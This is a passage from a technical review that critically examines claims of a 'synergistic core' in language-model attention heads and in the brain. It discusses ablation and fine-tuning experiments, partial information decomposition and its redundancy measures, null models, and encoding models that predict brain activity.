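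In all four families, the components that ranked higher on synergy than on redundancy were concentrated in the middle layers, and those that ranked higher on redundancy were in the early and late layers. The pattern appeared in both attention heads and experts, so an explanation that depended on some peculiarity of attention would not cover DeepSeek. But the four families are not independent tests, because all are transformers that learned to predict similar kinds of text. A quantity that varies smoothly with depth also has few possible shapes (rising, falling, peaking in the middle or dipping there), so a match between a middle peak in models and a peak in association cortex is less surprising than a match between two detailed maps would be.

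The pattern was absent from models with random weights and appeared gradually during the training of Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers saved copies at many points. A transformer's architecture therefore does not produce the pattern by itself. The evidence about training comes from one small model, and it does not identify what in training produces the pattern, because training changes almost everything about a model. An untrained model also writes nonsense, so if each saved copy generates its own reply, the text changes along with the network. Giving every copy the same passage to read would separate the two effects.

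Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the heads as a network, as Luppi and colleagues had done with brain regions. As in the brain, the synergy links formed an efficient network and the redundancy links a modular one. In both cases, strong and nearly uniform synergy links can be enough to produce both patterns, so these may not be two further resemblances to the brain.

The study left out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), except in DeepSeek, where the experts are MLPs. MLPs are the other main part of each layer and process each position in the text separately. They hold a large share of a model's parameters, and many researchers think they store factual knowledge. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, calculated similar scores with the MLPs included. Synergy was low at the input end whether they used the MLPs alone or added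 attention, but the peak differed. With the MLPs alone, synergy rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. With attention included, the peak was sharper and lay in the middle to late-middle layers.

### Switching heads off

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested what synergistic heads do by switching heads off one after another, either in order of their synergy ranking or in random order. They fed the intact model's reply to the damaged model token by token. At each point, they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities match. If the intact model gives one token 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, and the damaged model gives each 50 per cent, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Because both models see the same text throughout, an early error cannot lead the damaged model into a different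 reply and inflate every later difference.

The models' predictions changed more when the synergistic heads were disabled first. However, divergence measures how much the predictions change, not whether they get worse. A damaged model that would tell an equally good story about Mars in different words also gets a high score, and most of the imaginative prompts have no correct answer. The researchers therefore also added noise to the 25 per cent of heads with the highest synergy ranks and tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Performance fell disproportionately, so the change in predictions was not just a change in wording.

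Neither result follows from the definition of synergy. Persistent synergy is information about the future activity of the same two heads. Two heads could predict each other's next output lengths very well without contributing to the answer, and losing that synergy would then do no harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues regard the damage as confirming a theoretical prediction that synergy is fragile, since losing one source destroys the information it carries jointly with others. This fragility does not imply that synergistic heads matter for mathematics, which is a discovery about these models that needs its own explanation.

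The position of the synergistic heads might explain the effect. They are mostly in the middle layers, so switching them off first is largely the same as switching off the middle layers first. Random heads come from all depths and redundant heads mainly from the two ends, so neither comparison holds depth constant. Middle layers could be important for reasons unrelated to synergy. For example, heads there receive text that earlier layers have already processed, and later layers can still use their output. Depth could also work in the opposite direction, because damage near the input disturbs everything after it, so it is unclear how much of the effect position would explain.

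A fairer test would rank the heads within each layer, then compare removing the more synergistic half of every layer with removing the less synergistic half. Every layer would lose the same number of heads either way, so if removing the more synergistic heads still did more harm, their position in the network could not be the reason. Researchers should also match the two groups of heads on output size, since removing a head with large outputs will usually change the model's predictions more than removing one with small outputs.

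Riedl and Rosas call the synergistic core "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration", which goes further than the experiment allows. (Rosas also co-wrote the language-model study.) Supporting that claim would require evidence that damage to the core impairs tasks that require integration more than equally difficult tasks that don't. A fall in mathematics scores shows that the heads contribute to mathematics, but not that they do so by integrating information.

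Researchers can look for cooperation between heads by intervening on them directly, without using their recorded activity to choose them. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) did this with ten heads in GPT-2, an early language model with twelve layers. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had identified the heads involved in this task. The 2026 study replaced the outputs of different combinations of these heads with their average values and measured how much the model's preference for the right name changed. Heads have synergy in this sense if removing them together has an effect that their separate effects do not explain.

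Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when removed alone but did contribute in pairs. Removing heads one at a time, or scoring each separately, would miss these contributions. The strongest synergy was between heads that detect repeated patterns in the text and heads that suppress the repeated name. Two of the three heads are late in the model, in its tenth and eleventh layers, so heads outside the middle layers can contribute synergistically to an answer. But ten preselected heads cannot show where synergy is most common. This synergy also concerns the effect of heads on an answer, while ΦID synergy concerns information in their activity, so the heads with high ΦID synergy may not be the ones that contribute synergistically to the answer. Researchers could check by applying both methods to the same heads.

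### Training half of the heads

If synergistic heads matter most to a model's performance, training them should improve it more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They trained half of the heads at a time, choosing the synergistic core, the redundant core or a random selection. They used both supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own solutions and training makes the kinds that earn more reward more likely. Reinforcement learning ran for 5,000 steps, with eight solutions produced at each step. Each group consisted of five runs.

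With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic heads led to higher scores on MATH than training random heads (Hedges' g about 1.4) or redundant ones (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, with a small correction for sample size, so it doesn't measure how many more problems the model solved. For example, if scores within each group typically vary by only about 0.2 percentage points, a one-point gain gives a g of around 5.

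The effect size for the comparison with random heads is large but uncertain. With five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 and a rough 95 per cent interval of 0.1 to 2.7. But the comparison was demanding, because a random half of the heads contains on average half of the synergistic ones. The advantage over random heads should therefore be smaller than the advantage over redundant heads, and the researchers found that it was.

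For each run, they tested the model at six points between steps 2,500 and 5,000 and reported its best score on MATH, the same benchmark they used for the comparison. Taking the best of several scores favours whichever group's scores fluctuate more. If a run's scores have a standard deviation of two points, the best of six will exceed their average by about 2.5 points, compared with about 0.6 points if the standard deviation is half a point. They scored all three groups this way, so the procedure doesn't obviously favour synergistic heads, but it could enlarge or shrink the differences between groups. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting the score on another would avoid this.

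Supervised training produced no significant difference between the groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues connect this contrast to earlier work arguing that supervised training encourages memorisation while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, and they conclude that the synergistic core has a key role in generalising. That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, five runs per group are too few to establish that supervised training gives no advantage, because if the true effect were again 1.4, an experiment of this size would miss it about half the time. Second, the reinforcement learning and the test used different problems from the same dataset, MATH. Solving new problems of a familiar kind requires some generalisation, but problems of a different kind would provide a stronger test.

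Depth could explain this result as well. The redundant heads were concentrated near the input and output, and reinforcement learning might improve a model most through its middle layers, regardless of their synergy. Comparing heads within layers would settle this too. The experiment also used a different model from the one in which the core developed during training, so no one has yet shown the whole sequence in a single model, from the appearance of the core to its effect on learning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fine-tuning and do not know whether focusing on synergistic heads would speed up the original training.

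### Whether models need their middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues discuss several studies of pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. These studies found that the middle layers are among the easiest to remove. *ShortGPT* reported that language models contain more superfluous layers than researchers had expected. Lawson and Aitchison showed that models can learn to skip middle layers, and Sun and colleagues found that these layers represent information in a common way, so a model can often work without some of them. Another study concluded that early layers contribute more than intermediate ones.

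Some of the apparent conflict arises because pruning studies and PID define "redundant" differently. In pruning studies, a layer is redundant if the model performs about as well without it. A head could have high synergy with other heads and still be dispensable, because the information they carry jointly might not matter for the task. The pruning results are therefore compatible with a peak in synergy, but harder to reconcile with the claim that this synergy drives a model's performance.

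Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the pruning studies used the wrong tasks. They argue that a model can handle simple tasks with its early and late layers but needs the middle ones to combine information in new ways. They cite studies that found richer representations in the middle layers and linked those layers to performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that removing layers harms performance on multi-step mathematics more than on many other tasks.

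But long problems are sensitive to almost any damage. Suppose a model completes each step of a problem correctly 99 per cent of the time, and removing a layer reduces this to 95 per cent. On a one-step problem, the loss is 4 percentage points. On a ten-step problem where every step must be right, success falls from about 90 per cent to about 60. The layer contributes equally to each step, so the larger loss comes from the number of steps. To support their reply, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues would need to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty that differ in how much information the model has to combine.

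Their six prompt categories allow a first check. If they are right, switching off synergistic heads should affect grammatical corrections much less than it affects replies to complex prompts. The pruning experiments are hard to compare directly with theirs because removing a whole layer takes away its MLP along with its heads, while switching off the most synergistic heads leaves every MLP in place and damages many layers at once.

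### A second team and a different score

Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences provide the closest thing to a replication. They ran ΦID on the output lengths of attention heads in Qwen3-8B-Base while it solved GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found the same concentration of synergy in the middle layers. When they cumulatively removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most if they removed the synergistic heads first, less if they removed heads in random order, and least if they removed the redundant heads first.

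The results from Zhang and colleagues are useful evidence that the pattern does not depend on one team or on the sixty original prompts, but they are a weak check on the method because the team adopted nearly all of it. They used the same units, the same reduction of each head to one number, the same two ΦID quantities and three of the same model families. If any of those choices creates a false peak, it would do so in both studies. Their one notable change was to subtract the redundancy score from the synergy score instead of comparing ranks. They also compared heads from different regions of the model without matching them for depth.

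Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2026 under the title *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*. That version did not cite the January study, which the revised version names as one of its inspirations. It also made a claim about task difficulty that would be important if correct. The claim was based on ARC, a collection of school science questions divided into an easy set and a challenge set. Synergistic and redundant heads appeared mixed together on the easy set but separated into two groups on the challenge set. The paper called this separation a "physical phase transition".

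The evidence for this was a pair of diagrams, without statistics. A program drew them by making all the heads repel each other while springs pulled strongly linked heads together. The appearance of such diagrams depends on the program's settings as well as the data. A phase transition is an abrupt change that happens as some condition varies gradually, like water freezing as it cools. Two sets of questions give only two levels of difficulty, which is too few to show whether the change is abrupt. The sets may also differ in wording and length. The revised paper's abstract does not mention task difficulty.

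The first version also drew an even weaker parallel with the brain's energy use. It defined a layer's "energy loss" by how much the layer changes the size and direction of the vectors passing through it, found high values in the middle layers, and compared this with the high sugar consumption of association areas in primates. The formula has no connection with energy, because the layers of a standard transformer are all the same size and perform about the same number of calculations per token, however much each one changes its input.

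The revised version contains a better experiment on what middle layers represent. Zhang and colleagues wrote four-word sequences that followed rules such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common, so that "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same rule. They trained a simple classifier to identify the rule from what a layer added when the model read one vocabulary, then tested it on the other. The classifier did best in the middle layers, where the word the model had just read also became harder to recover. So the middle layers seem to carry information about the pattern that does not depend on the particular words.

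This is the sort of abstraction that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to synergy, and it peaks at a similar depth. But Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier on whole layers, so their result links abstraction to depth and does not show whether it is also linked to synergy. Running the classifier separately on the more and less synergistic heads of the same layer would test this more directly.

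A third study, *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026), also found a peak in the middle layers, but with a different score. In TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, the most important heads were in layers 8 to 16. The score adds the variability of a head's attention to half the mutual information it shares with each of the other heads in its layer. This shared information is closer to redundancy than to synergy, so the result does not replicate the synergistic core. If anything, it shows that quite different scores can peak in the middle layers.

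The estimates behind this score are also unreliable. In BERT, an older language model, Bouchaffra found that almost every pair of heads in the first layer shared 6.215 units of information, and interpreted this as uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples he used. The formula gives exactly this value whenever each example produces a different attention pattern in both heads, even if the two heads are unrelated.

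## Whether the two measurements are of the same thing

The studies of brains and of language models apply the same formulas for persistent synergy to very different recordings. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, what the target is, how long a time step lasts or which redundancy function to use, so researchers have to choose. Each choice can change the measured synergy even when the system stays the same. A synergistic core in both systems is evidence of a shared pattern only if these choices did not produce it.

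### Units and signals

Averaging the blood signal over a brain region turns many signals into one number, and so does keeping only the length of a head's output vector, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues did. Either step can create synergy.

Suppose a head outputs a vector of two numbers, each set to 0 or 1 by a separate fair coin. The vector shows how both coins landed, so each coin provides one bit about it and the two together provide two. Synergy therefore equals redundancy, and both may be zero. But the vector's length is 0 if both numbers are 0, 1 if only one of them is 1, and √2 if both are. Each coin alone provides half a bit about the length, while the two together provide 1.5 bits. By the PID equations, synergy now exceeds redundancy by half a bit, whichever redundancy function one uses. Adding the two numbers, roughly as fMRI adds up the activity of cells, has the same effect,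 because the sum, like the length, shows only how many of them are 1.

Keeping only the length of each head's output can also hide information. If two heads copy the same word from the text by changing their outputs' direction but not their length, their recordings will show no redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using length is a simplification and suggest measures that include direction. The distortion would matter more if it varied with depth. For example, if early heads encode information mostly in direction and middle heads mostly in length, or the reverse, the choice of signal could create or conceal a difference between layers.

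The size of the units matters too. Cutting a brain region in half produces two units that carry much of the same information, which raises redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose heads and experts because of a functional analogy with brain regions, but the comparison should help test whether that analogy holds. They could also have used single neurons or whole layers. Riedl and Rosas count the agreement between heads and experts as a check on the choice of unit, but this check is limited because the experts came only from DeepSeek and the heads only from the other families.

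Brain regions and attention heads also differ in how they can affect one another. Connected regions of the cortex usually send signals in both directions. A head passes information to later layers, at the current token and at later ones, but it can affect earlier layers only through the next token the model generates. If an early head and a late head have persistent synergy, some of it may come from the text rather than from an exchange inside the network.

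### Seconds and tokens

Brain recordings have a natural time axis. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues note that transformers have several possible time axes, and they count each generated token as one step. They could instead have followed a single token from layer to layer. A token step has no fixed duration, since a faster computer would produce the same series in less time.

The length of the time step affects how much information a signal's present value gives about its future. Suppose each value of a signal is 0.8 times the previous value plus new Gaussian noise. The present value then gives 0.51 nats of information about the next one (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If researchers record only every fourth step, the correlation between successive recordings falls from 0.8 to 0.41, and the information falls to 0.09 nats. An fMRI signal barely changes between scans 0.72 seconds apart, whereas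 an attention head's output can change completely from one word to the next.

The recordings also come from different situations. The resting scans contain what Luppi and colleagues call intrinsic information, which is present in the brain's spontaneous activity. A language model has no resting state because it computes nothing without text. All its heads respond to the same text, while people lying still with no task have no comparable shared input. Gelens and colleagues found synergy in the auditory cortex of marmosets as they listened, which suggests that the situation can matter a good deal.

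### Noise

Noise in a brain scan comes partly from the scanner and partly from breathing, heartbeat and the variability of the neurons themselves. In a language model, the text determines every attention head's output exactly, and randomness enters only if the model samples its next token. But in an analysis of two heads, the influence of the rest of the network also acts as noise, because it affects their future outputs in ways that can't be predicted from the current lengths of their output vectors.

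The amount of noise can change the balance between synergy and redundancy even when the connections stay the same. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, show this with two Gaussian sources that each have a variance of 20 and a covariance of 10. The target is half of the first source plus half of the second, plus noise with variance g. The two halves together contribute a variance of 15, so the total information is

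I(X, Y; T) = ½ ln[(15 + g) / g]

and each source alone provides

I(X; T) = I(Y; T) = ½ ln[(15 + g) / (3.75 + g)]

Because the sources are equally informative, MMI counts everything that one of them provides as redundancy, and the rest of the total as synergy. The formulas give these values, in nats:

| Noise variance g | Total information | Redundancy | Synergy | Synergy as a share of the total |
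|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 0.607 | 0.779 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.070 | 0.542 | 0.528 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.458 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.018 | 26% |

Synergy is larger than redundancy only while g is below 1.875. An observer would call the system synergistic at g = 1 and redundant at g = 2, although the target combines its sources in the same way in both cases. When noise is low, someone who knows one source is uncertain about the target mainly because they don't know the other, so learning it removes nearly all the uncertainty. As the noise approaches zero, synergy grows without limit. When noise is high, neither source provides much information about the target, and most of what they do provide overlaps because they are correlated.

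The size of a unit can affect how noisy it is. Suppose the target is the average of 100 cells that receive the same signal, each with independent noise of variance 100. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 1 and raises the share of synergy from 26 to 56 per cent. So the same wiring can look redundant in recordings of single cells and synergistic in recordings of a whole region.

### Comparing a system with random ones

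Dividing synergy by the total information does not solve this problem, as the last column of the table shows, because synergy and redundancy do not both grow in proportion to the total. Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random Gaussian systems with 1 nat of total information and another 10,000 with 3 nats. Most systems consisted mainly of unique information in the first group and mainly of synergy in the second.

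They solve this by comparing a system only with others that have the same total information. They first measure the system's total information and decompose it. Then they generate many random systems, with random weights and random correlations between the sources, and adjust the noise in each until its total matches. They report where the real system falls among the random ones. A normalised synergy of 0.9 means it has more synergy than 90 per cent of them. In simulations of one redundant, one unique and one synergistic system, the result stayed nearly constant while the noise varied a hundredfold.

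The researchers tested the method on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, using recordings from 15 people given LSD, 19 given ketamine and 14 given psilocybin, each also recorded on a placebo. For every recording, they drew 1,000 random sets of ten brain regions, split each set into two groups, and decomposed the information that the groups' present states provided about their joint future. On all three drugs, the raw values of synergy and every other component were lower than on the placebo. After dividing by the total, they found few significant differences, and those varied between drugs. With the null models, synergy was higher and redundancy lower on every drug.

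The direction of the result therefore depends on the normalisation. Both findings can be true, since synergy was lower on the drugs but higher than expected given the small total. The right comparison depends on the question, and the result of the second also depends on which random systems are used. Liardi and colleagues warn that null models are of little use if they do not resemble real systems, and that nobody knows what a biologically realistic null model of the brain would be.

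Normalising with null models made different redundancy functions agree better. The researchers repeated the analysis with common change in surprisal (CCS), which defines redundancy through the changes in surprise that the sources share, and checked whether MMI and CCS gave similar drug effects on synergy from person to person. The correlations after simple division were 0.07 for LSD, 0.22 for ketamine and −0.44 for psilocybin. With the null models they were 0.69, 0.74 and 0.79, although only the improvement for psilocybin was statistically significant.

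Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked heads on raw synergy and raw redundancy, without a correction of this kind, so any difference in total information between layers could affect the ranks. If pairs that include middle-layer heads carry more total information about their own future, the random Gaussian systems suggest that a larger share of it would count as synergy.

### Synergy between units that never interact

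The difficulty is more fundamental than noise, because with MMI two independent units can have a large amount of persistent synergy. The calculation below follows directly from the ΦID equations but does not come from a published paper.

Let one unit's present state provide a nats about its own next state, and let the other's provide b nats. The units never affect each other and share no inputs, so neither provides any information about the other's future. Call the smaller of a and b m. The sixteen terms then follow in steps:

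- The first unit provides a nats about the joint future and the second provides b, so MMI sets their redundancy about the joint future to m. Their redundancy about either unit's future alone is zero. The m nats must therefore be redundant in the present and synergistic in the future.
- The same argument with present and future exchanged gives another m nats that are synergistic in the present and redundant in the future.
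- The first unit's information about its own future, a nats, already accounts for everything it provides about the joint future. To cancel the extra m nats from the first step, the term for information that is unique to the first unit in the present and synergistic in the future must be −m. The second unit needs the same correction, and so does each unit with present and future exchanged, which makes four terms of −m.
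- Persistent redundancy is zero, and so are all other terms except the a and b nats that each unit provides about itself, and persistent synergy.

All sixteen terms must add up to the total information, which is a + b because the units are independent:

a + b + 2m − 4m + persistent synergy = a + b

Persistent synergy is therefore 2m, or twice the smaller of a and b. For the two unrelated signals in the earlier example, each keeping 0.8 of its value from one step to the next, it is about 1.02 nats, equal to all the information the pair carries about its future.

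The result affects how to interpret the absolute values in the brain studies, such as the average persistent synergy of about 2.4 to 2.5 in the 2022 scans. Those recordings kept only fluctuations with periods longer than about 11 seconds. If a signal has equal power at all of those frequencies and is sampled every 0.72 seconds, each value has a correlation of about 0.97 with the next. Two independent signals of this kind would have a persistent synergy of about 2.9 nats and no persistent redundancy. If the published values are in nats, smooth signals and the MMI formula could account for nearly all of the synergy without any interaction between regions.

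They do not explain as easily where synergy is high. If all units were independent, those with the most predictable signals would have the highest average synergy, so a map of synergy would show only how smooth each unit's signal is. The 2022 study tested this with scrambled signals, and the results count against smoothness as the reason the map matches other features of the cortex.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no such test for language models. Signals may also be smoother in the middle layers because of what the heads there respond to. Early heads respond largely to individual words and late heads help to choose the next word, so their inputs and outputs change at every step. Middle heads may respond more to the topic or the type of task, which changes slowly. This would produce a middle peak in persistent synergy even if the heads were independent. It would also explain why the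 peak is absent from untrained models, whose heads have not learned to follow a topic. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could test this with their existing recordings, since they would only need to calculate how well each head's length predicts its own next value.

### The two-bit copy

The independent units are a version of a long-standing problem for PID called the two-bit copy, in which a target records two independent coin flips and MMI finds a bit of redundancy. In *Shared Information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012) objected that MMI compares only how much information each source provides, without checking whether it is the same information.

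In their 2026 review, Liardi and colleagues describe the problem for time series. If two signals depend strongly on their own past and only weakly on each other, their information about the joint future should be mostly unique, but MMI counts it as redundancy, up to the amount that the less predictable signal provides. Synergy studies of brain dynamics use this arrangement. For example, in their work on competitive interactions, Luppi and colleagues take the present states of two regions as sources and their joint future state as the target. Barrett's result that several redundancy functions reduce to MMI for Gaussian variables does not cover this case, because it requires a single target variable and the joint future has two.

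Researchers disagree about whether independent sources can have redundancy. The four possible results of the two coins can be labelled A (both 0), B (only the second is 1), C (only the first is 1) and D (both 1). A 0 on the first coin rules out C and D, and a 0 on the second rules out B and D. If both show 0, an observer could learn from either coin that D did not happen. Bertschinger and colleagues make a related point about independent agents in game theory, who can each know the same fact without it being common knowledge between them.

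This defence depends on treating the target as a list of outcomes whose names don't matter, but researchers studying brain regions and attention heads need the names because they want to know which unit's future each unit predicts. The defence also does not make persistent synergy a measure of interaction, because independent coins do not affect each other even if they share information.

A redundancy function that gives zero for the two-bit copy avoids the problem. The first two steps of the calculation then give zero instead of m, no corrections are needed, and persistent synergy is also zero. Harder and colleagues proposed such a function soon after PID appeared, and Goodwell and Kumar later modified MMI so that uncorrelated sources have no redundancy.

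### Conflicting requirements

Switching to a different function has its own cost, because some reasonable requirements contradict each other. The 2026 review collects these results, many of which use a system of three coins. The first two coins are fair and independent, the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and the target consists of all three. Consider three requirements:

- Renaming the target's outcomes makes no difference.
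- Independent sources have no redundancy in a two-bit copy.
- No component of the decomposition is negative.

Any two of the coins determine the third, so the target contains only two bits. Apart from the names of its outcomes, the target is a copy of any pair of coins. By the first two requirements, there is no redundancy between any two coins. Each coin provides one bit, so the three together should provide three separate bits, but the target has only two. Some component must therefore be negative, which contradicts the third requirement.

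This conflict requires three sources, so it does not directly affect studies of pairs, but it would affect the analyses of larger groups that Neuroskeptic and others have called for. Another conflict arises with only two sources. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information that sources provide about a two-part target equals what they provide about the first part plus what they provide about the second once the first is known. Liardi and colleagues prove that no redundancy function can satisfy this rule along with the three basic conditions that Williams and Beer proposed. MMI breaks the rule for the independent units. The redundancy it assigns is zero for either unit's future, even when the other's future is known, but m nats for the two futures together.

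Riedl and Rosas accept that no redundancy function is best for every purpose and recommend choosing one based on the data and the question. They describe MMI as the standard choice for Gaussian variables. For other variables, they say it may be unsuitable but still gives an upper bound on redundancy. In PID, the difference between synergy and redundancy does not depend on the function chosen, so researchers who use MMI also report the highest synergy that any function meeting the basic conditions would give.

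It is sensible to choose a function by context, and the context here is a reason not to use MMI alone. The claim is that the parts of brains and language models integrate information. MMI gives a large amount of synergy even for unconnected parts, so it cannot support that claim without a further control.

The brain studies offer some evidence that their conclusions do not depend on MMI. Down and colleagues and Dohnány and colleagues both used other functions, and the target in the second study was the next state of a single region, so the two-bit copy problem does not arise. The MEG results also have the same direction under three functions once the researchers use null models.

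It is unclear which redundancy function the language-model study used. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues print the formula for I_min, which Williams and Beer proposed, but cite software by Mediano and colleagues. Riedl and Rosas write that the study used MMI, and they may well be right, since Rosas co-wrote it. I_min finds the less informative source for each outcome of the target and then averages, while MMI averages first and then finds the less informative source. The two can give different values, but both assign a full bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, so the objection applies in either case. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not report results for a second function or state whether the software treated the lengths as Gaussian, which could matter because lengths cannot be negative and may have a skewed distribution.

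### Why there is always a core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list as a parallel between brains and language models that some units in each are dominated by synergy and others by redundancy. By their measure, this would be true of almost any system, including a table of random numbers. They rank the units by synergy and by redundancy, then take the difference between each unit's two ranks. Both rankings use the same numbers, from one to the number of units, so the differences add up to zero across the system. Unless every unit has the same rank in both, some differences must be positive and others negative.

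Ranks also leave out the size of the differences. They would be the same whether synergy varied by 0.1 per cent or tenfold between the highest and lowest heads. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers then rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1. A curve that rises slightly in the middle can now look identical to one that rises steeply. The scaled curves therefore do not show whether one model has a stronger core than another, or whether any model's core is as pronounced as the brain's.

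The core is near the middle in all the trained models, whereas random numbers would put the peak at a different depth in each. Synergy is only one possible explanation for this regularity, because many other things also peak there. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite research that found the largest concentration of multilingual features (patterns of activity that respond to the same concept in several languages) in the middle layers, and other research suggesting that models perform best when more of their parameters are there. Bouchaffra's score also peaks in the middle, although it is closer to a measure of redundancy. A quantity unrelated to integration could produce the same curve if it depended on any of these properties.

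### Controls that would make the comparison fairer

The simplest control would be to pair heads recorded on different prompts, such as one head during the model's reply to a grammar question and another during its reply to a request for a poem. Each recording would keep its own smoothness and range of values, but the heads could not have affected each other or responded to the same text. The persistent synergy of these pairs would show how much synergy the formula gives for heads that do not interact. If the middle layers still had the highest synergy, the core would reflect properties of individual heads. If the peak disappeared, the original peak would depend on heads processing the same text together, though not necessarily on their exchanging information. Researchers would first have to remove gradual trends over the length of a reply, because these would remain in mismatched pairs.

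The same control can be run on brains by pairing a region in one person's resting scan with a different region in another person's. The two brains do not interact, so any synergy measured between the regions would come from the smoothness of each signal and from the formula.

Null models matched on total information would deal with differences in noise and in total information. Liardi and colleagues developed such models for PID and mention ΦID as a possible extension. With that extension, researchers could compare each pair of heads or regions with random pairs that carry the same amount of information about their future, and rank the units by how unusual their synergy is. Riedl and Rosas likewise recommend separate, matched null models for each model or layer, because differences in how variable the sources are can look like differences in synergy.

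They also recommend using a second redundancy function from a different family, one that could give a different result from the first. For this comparison, it should give zero for the two-bit copy. They also recommend running the whole analysis on simple systems whose decomposition is known, including one with only unique information. If the analysis finds synergy in that system, it would probably find it between independent heads as well.

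Recording whole vectors would remove the distortion from using lengths, but it requires much more data. Two heads with 128 outputs each, measured at two successive steps, give 512 variables, with more than 130,000 variances and covariances to estimate. A reply of 100 tokens is far too short to estimate them. Researchers could have the model read much longer texts, which is easy, or reduce each vector to the few directions in which it varies most. For the brain, they could replace each region's average with the activity pattern across the many small volumes that a scanner measures within it.

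## Predicting brain activity from language and vision models

Most researchers who compare brains with artificial networks use encoding models rather than measures of synergy. An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a text or image from a network's response to the same text or image. This approach avoids two problems with the synergy comparison, because the brain and the network receive the same input, and researchers use all the activity in a layer instead of reducing each component to one number. Encoding models have also been used for longer, so other researchers have had time to check what produces high prediction scores.

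### From a story to a score

Suppose volunteers listen to a story in a scanner. Researchers give a language model the transcript and record one layer's activity at each word. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019 that many of these studies use, that activity is a list of 1,600 numbers. The blood signal lags behind the words, so the researchers delay and smooth the network's activity to match. Then, for each voxel (a small volume of brain tissue), they fit 1,600 weights to estimate the voxel's response from those numbers.

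With so many weights, a close fit is easy to get. One widely used experiment recorded responses to 384 sentences, and a regression with 1,600 weights can fit 384 responses perfectly, noise included. Researchers usually prevent this with ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σₜ (yₜ − w · xₜ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here xₜ is the network's activity at time t, yₜ is the voxel's response, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses that they left out of the fitting. One common score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Another is

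R² = 1 − (squared error of the encoding model) / (squared error of guessing the average)

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average response in the training data, and negative for worse ones.

The brain's response to a sentence varies from one repetition to the next, and no model can predict the part that does not repeat. Many researchers so divide a model's score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score any model could get. If 10 per cent of a voxel's variance repeats and a model predicts 4 per cent of the total variance, its normalised score is 40 per cent. A model can therefore have a high normalised score while predicting only a small share of what the scanner recorded.

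Because the researchers fit the weights, a layer can predict a voxel's response even if no single unit behaves like that voxel. The layer only has to contain something that varies with the response. If a voxel responds more strongly to long sentences, any layer that encodes sentence length will predict its response, whether or not the network and the brain process sentences in the same way.

### The case for shared computation

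In the most cited of these studies, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models on three datasets, as Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Ten people read short passages in a scanner, five read single sentences while electrodes recorded from the surface of their brains, and five listened to stories in a scanner. GPT-2 XL predicted the responses best, and in one dataset it accounted for all of the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain responses better. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Transformers with random weights also did surprisingly well, and Schrimpf and colleagues thought the architecture itself might favour brain-like processing.

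*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) examined the order of processing. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven had electrodes in the four language areas that the researchers analysed. For every electrode and every layer of GPT-2 XL, the researchers fitted a separate encoding model at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then noted when each layer best predicted brain activity.

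Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL matched later brain activity in three of the four areas. These results come from the 1,709 words that the model predicted correctly.

| Area | Electrodes | Correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order (rank correlation −0.24) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
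| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

These correlations, including the 0.85, describe the order of the peaks, not how much brain activity the model predicted. In the temporal pole, the peak moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for the first layer to about 400 milliseconds after it began for the last. Goldstein and colleagues found the same order with Llama 2, a newer model, but not with features from traditional linguistics, such as speech sounds and parts of speech.

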